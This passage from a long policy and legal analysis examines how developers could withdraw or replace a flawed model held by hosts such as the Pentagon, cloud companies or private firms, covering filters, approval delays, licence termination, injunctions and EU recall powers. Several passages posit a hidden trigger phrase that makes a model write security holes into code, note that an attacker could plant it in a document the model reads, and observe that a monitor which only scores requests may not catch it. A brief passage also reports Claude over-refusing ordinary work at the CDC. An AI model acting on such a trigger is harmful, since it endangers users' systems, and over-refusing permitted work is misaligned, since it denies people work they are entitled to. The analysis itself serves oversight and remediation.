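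Once the Pentagon gave the order, Palantir or another contractor could probably stop sending requests to the flawed version within hours. This is an inference from how such platforms work, because there is no public example of an emergency withdrawal from a classified network. Until the requests stopped, Claude Gov's monitor would be little help, because it cannot block anything and might give a low risk score to a trigger made of harmless-looking words. The operator could install its own filter if Anthropic told it what the trigger was.

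The Pentagon might doubt the warning, because it had accused Anthropic of wanting to shut off Claude during a war, and Anthropic would now be asking it to stop using Claude, possibly during one. But this kind of flaw is much easier to confirm than to discover. Officials could enter the trigger on their own copy of Claude and examine the code it produced, without trusting Anthropic.

The Pentagon would find it harder to trust the corrected version. It could check that the old trigger no longer worked, but not that there were no others. A new version is also the only way Anthropic could introduce harmful behaviour, which is what the government's lawyers said they feared. The Pentagon might take the discovery of the flaw as evidence that the lawyers were right, and drop Claude instead of accepting a repair.

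Dropping a model takes far longer than pausing it. Just before the Pentagon's ban on Claude, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that the military might wait three months or more for a comparable tool on its classified networks. On 10 September, more than six months after President Trump's order, Michael, who had an interest in reporting good progress, told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

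The next withdrawal should be less disruptive because the Pentagon now has several models. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. If one model turned out to be flawed, a unit could switch to another while the first was out of use, as long as the unit's software worked with both.

If the flawed model came from OpenAI, the company's cleared staff might be able to block the trigger by updating a filter. This would protect users sooner than waiting for the Pentagon to act, but only if the staff could install the update without the Pentagon's approval. Otherwise OpenAI would have to persuade the same officials as Anthropic would, although it would already have cleared staff there to explain the problem.

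The Pentagon would have to find the damage already done, because only the government and its contractors could search any saved prompts and trace faulty code into other classified systems. Anthropic's engineers could join the search only if the Pentagon gave them access.

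## Replacing a flawed model with a corrected one

A host can stop a flawed model without a replacement, but people who depend on a model will not go without one for long, so the developer also has to get a corrected version into use. This is harder than stopping the old model because it takes several decisions, usually by different organisations, and the old copy can remain even after all of those decisions have been made.

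With ordinary software, a supplier can often correct a few lines of code and send customers only the change. A flaw in a model's behaviour rarely has such a precise location, because it arises from the combined effect of many weights. This helps explain why, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, Anthropic has to replace a Claude model instead of patching it. Even changes that customers ask for come as new models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the company built those models based on feedback from government users.

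### From training to deletion

The developer first makes the corrected version, normally by training the existing weights further on examples of the right behaviour, which is much quicker than training a new model from scratch. This further training can change how the model handles unrelated tasks, and it might not fully remove the flaw. For example, if a rare trigger phrase makes the model write security holes into code, the model might learn to ignore the exact words in the training examples but still respond to a slightly different phrase.

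The developer then delivers the new weights, and the host tests them. The Pentagon's method of comparing a new model's answers with earlier ones works well for noticing that a new version has become worse at something, but it is poorly suited to confirming this repair. The flawed and corrected versions would give similar answers to every prompt without the trigger, so the testers need the developer to tell them what to look for.

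After testing, someone has to approve the new version, move applications to it, and retire and delete the old one. The table lists who can block each step.

| Step | Partner cloud | Customer's own hardware | Classified network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the corrected version | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Deliver it | Cloud company | Customer | Pentagon or contractor |
| Test it | Cloud company; customers for their own applications | Customer | Cloud company and Pentagon |
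| Approve it | Cloud company | Customer | Pentagon |
| Switch applications over | Each customer | Customer | Contractor and the units that use the model |
| Retire and delete the old copy | Cloud company | Customer | Contractor or Pentagon |

The court record supports the entries on testing and approval for classified networks. Most of the others are inferences from who runs the machines. Microsoft Foundry is an exception, because Anthropic runs Claude there itself and does most of what the cloud company does elsewhere. A connected installation of Gemini is another, because Google manages the software and could probably install a new version and stop the old one.

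Usually, though, the developer controls only the first step. The Pentagon did not dispute in court that it decides when to deploy any future Claude model, so Anthropic cannot make the Pentagon accept a corrected one.

Each request on Amazon Bedrock names a particular model version, so adding a corrected version to the catalogue does not switch over applications that still request the old one. Amazon could force customers to switch by retiring the old version, but any application they had not yet updated would then stop working.

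The host also has to choose when to stop the flawed version. If it waits for the replacement, users stay exposed to the flaw through training, delivery, testing and approval. Stopping the flawed version first leaves users without a model until the replacement is ready. Sometimes the host can avoid both problems by going back to an earlier version that it has already tested and approved. This could take minutes, provided that the host has kept a copy and the earlier version does not have the same flaw. But a host that keeps old versions may also keep the flawed one, which a team that dislikes the replacement could start using again.

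### Changing the filters first

A developer can make a quicker but partial repair by changing the safety stack instead of the model. If it knows what triggers the flaw, it can add a filter that blocks the trigger, without changing the weights or asking customers to adapt to a new model. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a better classifier for Fable 5 and restored the model 19 days after suspending it. The classifier probably took less time than that, since the 19 days include the wait for the US government to lift its order.

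A filter helps only where the developer runs it or a host agrees to install it. Anthropic can change the filters on its own service without anyone else's help, but it needs Amazon's cooperation on Bedrock and the customer's on an air-gapped site. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that on Pentagon systems it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems", so the Pentagon or a contractor would have to add the filter. OpenAI, which says it will run its own safety stack on classified networks, could act faster if the Pentagon did not have to approve each change. A developer may also have to adjust its filters to suit the customer rather than itself, as Google reportedly must for the US government.

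A filter can easily block a flaw's trigger if the trigger is a fixed string of words. If the trigger is a meaning that users can express in many ways, a filter strict enough to catch all of them will also block harmless requests. Filtering the model's output would be harder still, because the filter would have to recognise a well-hidden security hole in otherwise working code. And if the developer knows that the model sometimes writes such holes but not why, it cannot reliably tell which requests to block.

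Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are a small real example of a repair without a withdrawal. Anthropic resolved them with its partners and the government. In an email quoted by the California court, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved". The email is from an exchange that began on 4 December 2025, so the repair was still incomplete then. The court order does not give the date the refusals began, so it is unknown how long they took to resolve.

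The order also doesn't explain what Anthropic and its partners changed. If a filter was causing the refusals, they could have relaxed it for the CDC alone. If the refusals came from the model's training, they might have had to change its standing instructions or give the agency a different model. Either way, the CDC wanted the change because it was asking for a model that refused less. Anthropic and its partners might not have that advantage in a safety emergency. A customer has less reason to help when the developer wants to block more requests or replace a model that seems to work well.

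### How long approval takes

There are no published figures for how long the Pentagon takes to approve a new version of a model it already uses. The nearest evidence concerns new suppliers or new systems, which should take longer to approve.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". According to the article, the swap itself takes minutes, but it is slow to get a replacement through the security reviews required for a classified system and to disconnect the old model from each tool that uses it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

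Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. Much of that time presumably went into preparing the isolated system to run such a model. A second version could use the same machines and connections, and testers would already know how to examine it. Weeks seems a more reasonable guess than months for an update from an existing supplier, but no public case confirms it.

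The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, set a target for deploying new models in its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It complained of working with models that are "months or years old" and ordered its chief AI office to agree with suppliers on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It also made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also interprets the target as a schedule for delivering and integrating models.

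The 30-day figure is a target for getting new capabilities to users, not a deadline for repairing a fault. The 30 days are counted from a model's public release. Claude Gov is available only to national security customers, so a corrected version of it might have no public release to count from. The strategy also sets no deadline for retiring an old model, so a unit could install the corrected version on day 30, keep running the flawed one, and still meet the target.

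Other parts of the strategy could speed up a repair:

- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the memorandum names testing, certification and security authorisation among the obstacles to remove.
- Programme managers must insist on modular designs that outside companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. This would make it harder for a contractor to hold up the switch to a new version.

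But faster approval leaves less time to find a new model's flaws. The strategy accepts this, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The California court rejected the Pentagon's fear of sabotaged updates partly because the department tests every new Claude model extensively. If the department shortens those tests to meet a 30-day target, that reasoning becomes less convincing for any developer's models, including Anthropic's.

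### Why a customer might keep the old version

A customer that refuses a corrected model may have good reasons. People who have used one version for months know which prompts it handles poorly and which answers to check. Kahn worries that after a switch, staff will look for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. According to Scientific American, the heaviest users are the most exposed because they have built the most elaborate routines around the old model.

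Software built on a model has the same problem. A program may depend on answers in a particular format, and its programmers may have adjusted its instructions until one version of the model worked as intended. A replacement that scores better on every general test can still break that program. A hospital or an army may also have spent months validating the whole system and would have to repeat some of that work.

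Take a company whose programmers use the flawed version, and suppose that it already plans to move to the next major model in six months. It estimates a 1% chance each month that the trigger appears, and a cost of $1 million to clean up afterwards. Waiting then costs 6 × 1% × $1 million, or $60,000, on average. If adopting the corrected version now means an extra round of testing and rewriting that costs $200,000, the company saves money by waiting. (These numbers are invented.)

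The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the company sells its software, a security hole might cost its customers $10 million, which raises the average loss from waiting by $600,000. The company would bear little of that unless its customers could sue. The 1% is also unlikely to stay that low, because an attacker who learns the trigger can put it in a document that the model will read, which could make it almost certain to appear in the next month. A warning detailed enough to persuade customers to switch could help an attacker do this.

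A developer can make it easier for customers to switch by changing as little as possible in the corrected version and leaving new features for a later release. It can also tell customers which behaviour has changed, so that they know what to retest. Combining an urgent repair with a major upgrade makes switching harder, because customers have to accept all of the changes to get the one they need.

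### Withholding the next version

A developer that has no access to a deployed copy still has the next model, which its customer will want. At the appeals hearing in May 2026, Axios reported, Judge Gregory Katsas said everyone knew the Pentagon would need another model "three months from now", because AI would be totally different by then. The court wrote in its September opinion that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

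The government's conduct suggests that it values new versions highly. In April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, White House officials were discussing the company's new Mythos model with Amodei. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy it. An agency that wants a new model that much might well agree to retire an old one to get it.

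This leverage works slowly, however. If a customer takes a new model every three months and the developer discovers a flaw at a random point between deliveries, the next delivery is six weeks away on average. The customer may also manage for some time without a new model, since it would fall behind its rivals only gradually, whereas a model that writes code with security holes can do serious damage in a day.

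Withholding new versions also works badly as a response to a flaw, because the next version may contain the repair. If Anthropic refuses to deliver a corrected model until the Pentagon stops using the flawed one, the Pentagon must either work without Claude or keep running the flawed copy. If it keeps running the flawed copy, Anthropic's pressure has prolonged the danger. It would be safer to deliver the corrected version at once and withhold only later upgrades, but that would put little pressure on a customer that already has a working, corrected model.

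Customers can also switch suppliers. The Pentagon now has models from OpenAI and xAI, so a supplier that withholds its next version may lose the work. This could improve safety, since a unit that moves to a competitor's model stops using the flawed one. Withholding an update is still a strange form of leverage, because it works by driving the customer away, and the customer may keep the old copy as a backup.

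Some customers may also be able to make their own repairs. Microsoft has rights to the code for further training OpenAI's finished models. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) says the Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems "with or without their participation". With those rights, usable weights and enough skilled staff, the Pentagon could try to remove a flaw through further training without the developer's help. It would know less than the developer about how the model was made and could introduce new faults, but it would no longer need the developer's next version just to fix the flaw.

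A developer can use its leverage better before anyone finds a flaw, when it is negotiating the delivery of a new model. It can ask the customer to agree to stop using any seriously faulty version within a fixed number of days, and to delete that version once a replacement works. The Pentagon might refuse, given how strongly it objected to Anthropic's limits on use. It might be more willing if the duty applied only to faults that Pentagon testers could reproduce, because the developer could not then invoke the clause over a disagreement about a military operation.

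## Forcing a private host or customer to stop

When a company ignores a developer's warning and keeps running a flawed model, the developer can take the company to an arbitrator or a court. The developer would have to show that the company has lost the right to run the model, and that the remedy should be an order to stop rather than a payment. There is little direct precedent. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for money or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The best guide is therefore US case law on software and patent licences.

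### Ending the licence

A licence normally lasts as long as the agreement that grants it, so the developer would first look for a way to end the agreement. Most licensing agreements let one side terminate after a material (serious) breach by the other, according to the textbook chapter *Term, Termination and Breach* (Contreras, 2022). The injured side sends written notice of the breach and may terminate if the other side does not fix it within a set period, often 30 days.

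This procedure is slow for an emergency, and it may not apply. A host that runs a flawed model has usually broken no promise, and refusing to stop is a breach only if the contract required the host to stop when asked. If the developer had promised that the model would work as described, the developer might itself be in breach. Contreras notes that a party generally cannot terminate because of its own breach.

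Some contracts also allow either side to terminate without giving a reason. The developer then does not have to prove anything, but it must wait out the notice period and may lose the customer's business for all its other models.

The wording of the notice also matters. In *Mextel v. Air-Shields*, a case Contreras describes, a customer wrote to the designer of an electronic controller, listed its failings and warned of "appropriate action", which could include termination. The court held that a threat to terminate in future was not a clear notice of termination. A developer anxious to keep a large customer might write a similar letter. A clearer notice would name the model version, cite the contract clause and state the hour by which use must end.

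Even a serious breach may not end an irrevocable licence. In December 1998 Nano-Proprietary, a Texas company, granted Canon an "irrevocable" and "perpetual" licence to its flat-panel display patents for a single payment (Mondaq, *Fifth Circuit Finds License Irrevocable*). Canon then formed a joint venture with Toshiba. The trial court found that Canon had in effect sublicensed the patents to the venture, which the agreement forbade, and let Nano-Proprietary terminate the agreement (*Nano-Proprietary, Inc. v. Canon, Inc*, Fifth Circuit, 2008). The appeals court agreed that Canon had no right to sublicense, but held that the agreement "could not be terminated, notwithstanding a material breach" (quoted in Courthouse News).

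A company with an irrevocable licence to a model could therefore break a safety promise and keep the model, though it might have to pay damages. "Perpetual" is weaker, since it means only that the licence has no end date. The parties can also write exceptions into an irrevocable licence. In *Tekelec v. Verint*, another patent dispute, the Fifth Circuit described an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence that the owner could still terminate for missed payments. A developer could reserve a similar right to end the use of a dangerous version. Microsoft and OpenAI have not said whether Microsoft's licence is irrevocable.

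### Conditions and promises

If the contract requires the host to stop using the model after a safety notice and the host continues, the developer's remedy depends partly on whether that requirement is a condition of the licence or a separate promise, called a covenant. A condition makes the host's permission to use the model depend on compliance, so continued use can infringe the developer's copyright. If the requirement is a covenant, the host still has a licence and has only broken the contract, and the usual remedy is money.

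The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen let anyone copy and change his group's files for free, "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names or the copyright notices. The trial court treated the requirements as promises and refused a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. The appeals court disagreed, holding that "provided that" normally creates a condition under California law and that damages alone would not protect Jacobsen's right to control how others used his work. The parties had admitted there might be no way to calculate his losses.

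The appeals court, however, sent the case back without granting the injunction itself. In January 2009 the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown that he was likely to suffer real harm before the case was decided.

Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for copyright owners to treat a breach of a licence as infringement. Blizzard's terms for its game World of Warcraft forbade bots, and MDY sold a bot called Glider. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), MDY conceded that players who used Glider broke the terms, but argued that they had broken only a covenant. The court agreed, holding that a player who goes beyond the licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work.

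A computer copies software into memory every time it runs it, so the court worried that an owner who could make every rule a condition could treat "any disfavored conduct during software use" as infringement (quoted in Terekhov, *MDY v. BLIZZARD*, 2010). *Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), on Eric Goldman's blog, found that the decision drastically narrowed infringement claims and asked how it could be reconciled with *Jacobsen*. One answer is that Katzer copied and distributed files, which copyright law covers directly, whereas playing a game with a bot involves no copying beyond what the game already requires.

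A ban on using a model for surveillance resembles the ban on bots because it concerns what people do with the model while it runs, so breaking it would probably be only a breach of contract. A term under which a safety notice ends permission to copy a named version into memory is closer to *Jacobsen*, though the host could reply that the Ninth Circuit rejected this approach. The developer's position is strongest if the notice ends the entire licence to that version, because the host would then have no permission to copy it at all.

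Blizzard's terms required World of Warcraft players to destroy their copies and uninstall the game immediately after termination, according to *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case* (2010) on Barry Sookman's blog. Blizzard could also alter the game on players' machines remotely without telling them, so it relied less on their compliance than an AI developer does when its model runs on someone else's servers.

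Customers have good reason to resist conditions. If a licence is "subject to" compliance with the whole contract, a customer who pays an invoice a day late could lose the licence without notice and face infringement claims. The National Law Review therefore advises customers to replace "subject to" with "in accordance with", which turns the conditions back into promises. A developer is more likely to get a condition limited to safety notices than one covering the whole contract.

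### Copyright and trade secrets in weights

Breaking a license condition can make continued use an infringement only if the developer owns a copyright in the weights, and the developer may not own one. US copyright protects human authorship. People choose a model's training data and methods, but a largely automatic process sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this with prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office likens to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. They also note that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights may be purely functional.

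The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people cannot read it. A host that keeps a model copies the whole file, like someone who pirates a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. No court appears to have settled the question, but practitioners also lean against copyright. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) says that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright or, as bare numbers, for a patent, and that the United States has no separate right protecting databases.

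Trying to rely on copyright can also expose a developer's trade secrets. The owner of a US work normally has to register it before suing, and registration requires depositing material from the work. According to a 2026 legal guide on Mondaq, at least part of that deposit becomes public and stops being a trade secret.

Trade secret law is more promising. It protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether a person or a machine produced it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can sue a company that received a secret under a duty to limit its use and then used it without consent. A court can order the company to stop. That describes a host that received weights in confidence and kept running them after its permission ended. Because the Act covers using a secret as well as copying it, the developer could avoid the argument over copies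 in memory.

The developer must still show that the permission ended, because a host with a valid licence is using the trade secret with consent, however dangerous the model has become. The trade secret claim also fails once the weights are public. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that reverse engineering a product is lawful under the Act, so a company that used a model's answers to train an imitation would have a defence unavailable to a host holding the original weights.

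A host's promise to stop using a model can also bind it as an ordinary contract, even if no copyright or trade secret protects the model. Henderson and Lemley warn that federal copyright law may override state contract law where an agreement in effect creates a copyright in something nobody can own. They consider terms that restrict competition the most vulnerable and terms about responsible use less so. A negotiated duty to stop using a dangerous version seems safer still, since it resembles a product recall more than a claim to own information. But because the developer's claim would rest on contract, a court would need a reason to order the host to stop instead of awarding damages.

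### Emergency arbitration and injunctions

Many commercial contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which can be faster than a court. Under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, the association appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day of a proper request, and the arbitrator sets a schedule within two business days of being appointed. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints one within two days and expects an order within 15 days of the arbitrator receiving the file.

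These orders can control how large technology companies run their services. In 2013 an emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to resume moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's platform, and a federal court in New York confirmed the order that October. Court confirmation is important because a judge, unlike an arbitrator, can punish a company that ignores the order by holding it in contempt and fining it until it obeys.

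Without an arbitration clause, the developer would go straight to court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, but an order granted without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. The developer would then seek a preliminary injunction and, if it won the case, a permanent one.

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces, the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wins a case does not automatically get a permanent injunction. It noted that it had taken the same approach to copyright. The owner has to show that:

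- it has suffered an injury that nothing can fully repair;
- money and other legal remedies would not be adequate;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must also show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. If the model plants security holes in code, irreparable harm is hard to prove because the developer must show injury to itself, and most of the harm falls on people who use the host's software. The developer could cite damage to its reputation and possible lawsuits. A court would consider the danger to everyone else mainly under the public interest.

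The host would argue that shutting down a model which a hospital or payment system depends on would also harm the public. This argument is much weaker if a corrected version is ready. The host might also argue that the developer was using a minor fault to push it into an expensive upgrade. Justice Kennedy raised a similar concern in his separate opinion in *eBay*, that patent owners can use the threat of an injunction to demand excessive fees. The developer could respond by offering the corrected version at no extra charge and by withdrawing the flawed one from its own service first, because it would struggle to convince a judge that a model was too dangerous for one host while it was still selling that model to others.

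The developer's willingness to license the model would not automatically defeat its case, since the Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. Delay might defeat it, because a judge will doubt that harm is urgent if the developer knew about the flaw for two months before suing. The developer also has to prove the flaw without publishing the trigger, so it would need the court to seal that evidence. If the host runs the model for the US government, the government's immunity from copyright and patent injunctions may rule out those claims.

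An order to stop should also require the host to delete its copies of the model and certify that it has done so. Ordinary audit clauses are too slow to verify the deletion in an emergency. Oracle's standard software terms, for example, have required 45 days' notice of an audit. A contract for frontier models would need to let the developer inspect the relevant servers within days.

### If the developer goes bankrupt

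A developer's bankruptcy can leave a customer with a lawful copy of a model and nobody to withdraw or repair it. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee managing the company can reject contracts under which both sides still have duties. This once put licensees at risk of losing technology they relied on, so Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code in 1988, as Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) recounts.

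If the trustee rejects a licence, *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* lets the licensee either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property, including any exclusivity, and go on paying royalties. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so a licensee could probably use the section for weights even if copyright doesn't protect them. A bank or cloud company that holds a model's weights under a licence could benefit, but someone who only sends requests to a cloud company's copy has no weights to keep.

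The licensee keeps its rights only as they stood just before the bankruptcy and gains none in anything the developer creates afterwards, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. It would have no claim under section 365(n) to a corrected model that the developer trained later. It also could not make the trustee train one, because the section excludes most other orders to perform the contract.

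If the contract let the developer suspend a dangerous version, the trustee could argue that this power still applied, since the licensee keeps only the rights it had. But someone would have to discover the flaw and send the suspension notice, and a bankrupt developer may have dismissed its safety researchers. The original contract could guard against this by authorizing an independent body to send the notice.

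### Withdrawal orders under the EU AI Act

Public authorities can sometimes demand a restriction or withdrawal that no contract requires. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including American developers.

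The process can begin with a "structured dialogue" between the provider and the AI Office, part of the Commission. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take the matter no further. Recital 164 of the EU AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. Those rules normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can act sooner in urgent cases.

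It is less clear whether an order to the developer covers copies that a partner holds. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a screening tool, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it includes taking it out of service or disabling it for organisations that already have it. If the terms mean the same for models, a withdrawal would end new sales but let a bank keep running its copy, and the Commission would have to order a recall to cover that copy.

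Article 93 also applies only to providers. The provider of an OpenAI model is presumably OpenAI, even when Microsoft runs the model and sells access to it. The Act defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems, so that category does not obviously cover a cloud company that only serves somebody else's model.

An order to recall the model might therefore require OpenAI only to do everything it can, including using all its contractual rights against Microsoft. If Microsoft still lawfully refused, OpenAI would have complied. On a stricter reading, OpenAI would have to get the model recalled, and could be fined if the contract it had signed left it unable to. Developers would then have a strong reason to insist on recall rights before handing over weights, but they could also be fined for a partner's decision. The text of Article 93 does not settle which reading is correct.

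The Commission might not need to settle that question, because national authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and Microsoft is itself the provider of one such AI system, Copilot. A company that retrains a model heavily enough can also become the provider of the modified version. A formal finding that a model is dangerous would make it much harder for any host to tell its customers or a judge that the developer was exaggerating. None of these powers would necessarily stop the same model from running for users outside the EU.

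The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms this. A system that the German armed forces built on Gemini and used only for defence would be exempt, but a bank using the same version would not. Police forces and border agencies are harder to classify because, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes, national security, which the Act leaves to member states, is difficult to separate from public security.

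### State laws and developers' own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must cover how the developer would identify and respond to such incidents, but the law does not list the ability to withdraw a deployed model among its requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. It does not appear to expressly require developers to be able to recall a model.

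California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. But the requirement covered only models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to be able to stop a copy on a customer's own servers.

Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties if a developer fails to follow its own framework. A promise in that framework to stop deploying a model that has become too dangerous could therefore oblige a Californian developer to act, though not its partners. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised to take a model out of deployment and replace it with a less capable one if it could not otherwise reduce a serious risk. For models that needed stricter safeguards, the policy also required Anthropic to document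 how copies in a partner's environment met the same standard.

Anthropic has since revised the policy, but even the 2025 version would not by itself have let Anthropic make a partner stop, because the partner had not signed it. A framework would be more useful if the developer promised to release a model only to hosts that had agreed in writing to remove it on demand.

### From notice to injunction in the test case

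Suppose a software company runs the flawed version on its own servers, with weights it can read. The developer sends a warning and a demonstration of the trigger. The company replies that its programmers will never enter the trigger words, and that it will upgrade next year.

The table compares two possible contracts. One lets the developer suspend any version on safety grounds with 48 hours' notice. The other only lets it end the whole agreement with 30 days' notice. Both provide for emergency arbitration. The times for the arbitrator's order and the court's confirmation are estimates based on the arbitration rules and the Yahoo case.

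| Step | With a 48-hour safety clause | With 30 days' notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer sends formal notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Company's right to run the version ends | Day 2 | Day 30 |
| Developer requests an emergency arbitrator | Day 3 | Day 31 |
| Arbitrator orders the company to stop | Days 10 to 20 | Days 38 to 48 |
| Court confirms the order, if the company still refuses | Days 25 to 50 | Days 53 to 78 |

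With an irrevocable licence and no exception for safety, there may be no day on which the company has to stop.

Without an arbitration clause, a judge might grant a temporary order within a week of the company's right ending, but a contested preliminary injunction would more likely take one to three months. Disputes over what a licence means can last far longer. Jacobsen waited almost a year for the appeals court to overturn the first refusal of an injunction. Sun Microsystems accused Microsoft of breaking its licence for the Java programming language and won an injunction in November 1998, but more than a year later the two companies were still arguing over whether the terms at issue limited the licence or were separate promises (*Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, Northern District of California, 2000).

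The formal notice could have an effect well before any of these orders. Once it arrives, the company can no longer say that it did not know about the flaw, and any customer who suffers a break-in through one of the security holes can show that the company knew and kept using the model. The developer should also send the notice to the company's lawyers and insurers, who would probably see that risk sooner than its programmers.

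## What US government AI contracts let a developer refuse or stop

A developer cannot count on a court to make the US government stop using a model, so it has to rely on its contract. Public debate about these contracts has mostly been about whether a developer can refuse uses it objects to, such as mass surveillance. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a version of its model needs a different power, which is to stop the government from using that version for any purpose. The known contract terms cover refusals in some detail but barely mention flaws.

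### The "any lawful use" policy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 ordered the department's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under that language, the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit what the military may do with a model, but the developer's usage policy does not. A developer that wants a further limit has to persuade the Pentagon to write it into the contract.

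The order came about six months after the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's contract had no "all lawful use" clause and expressly banned domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. His account relies partly on private sources and is wrong on some points. For example, it says Claude Gov's monitor could refuse requests, but the California court later found that the monitor could only score them. The court record does confirm that Anthropic's usage policy contained limits of this kind on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

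When the Pentagon asked to renegotiate, one disagreement was over who could switch the model off. According to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon offered to promise to keep the ability to "override or disable the AI system" but wanted to add the words "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the Pentagon avoid keeping the promise. The Pentagon might decide, for instance, that an off switch was inappropriate because an enemy could use it. Even without those words, the clause would have let the Pentagon, not Anthropic, switch the model off.

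Anthropic refused to give up its two limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Its critics reply that the law permits too much. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Warner's office (2026) criticised the January strategy for not addressing governance.

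Both sides are arguing about what the military uses a model for. A unit that keeps using a model with a dangerous flaw is normally acting within the law, so "any lawful use" gives the developer no grounds to object. But a contract with that phrase could also include a separate clause on faulty versions, and the Pentagon could accept one without letting a company judge its operations.

### OpenAI's agreement

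OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The best public source is OpenAI's own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes a few paragraphs of the contract. These paragraphs allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

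That restriction on weapons applies only where existing rules require a human. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that OpenAI's contract permits surveillance or weapons that are lawful and within Pentagon policy, while the bans Anthropic wanted would not.

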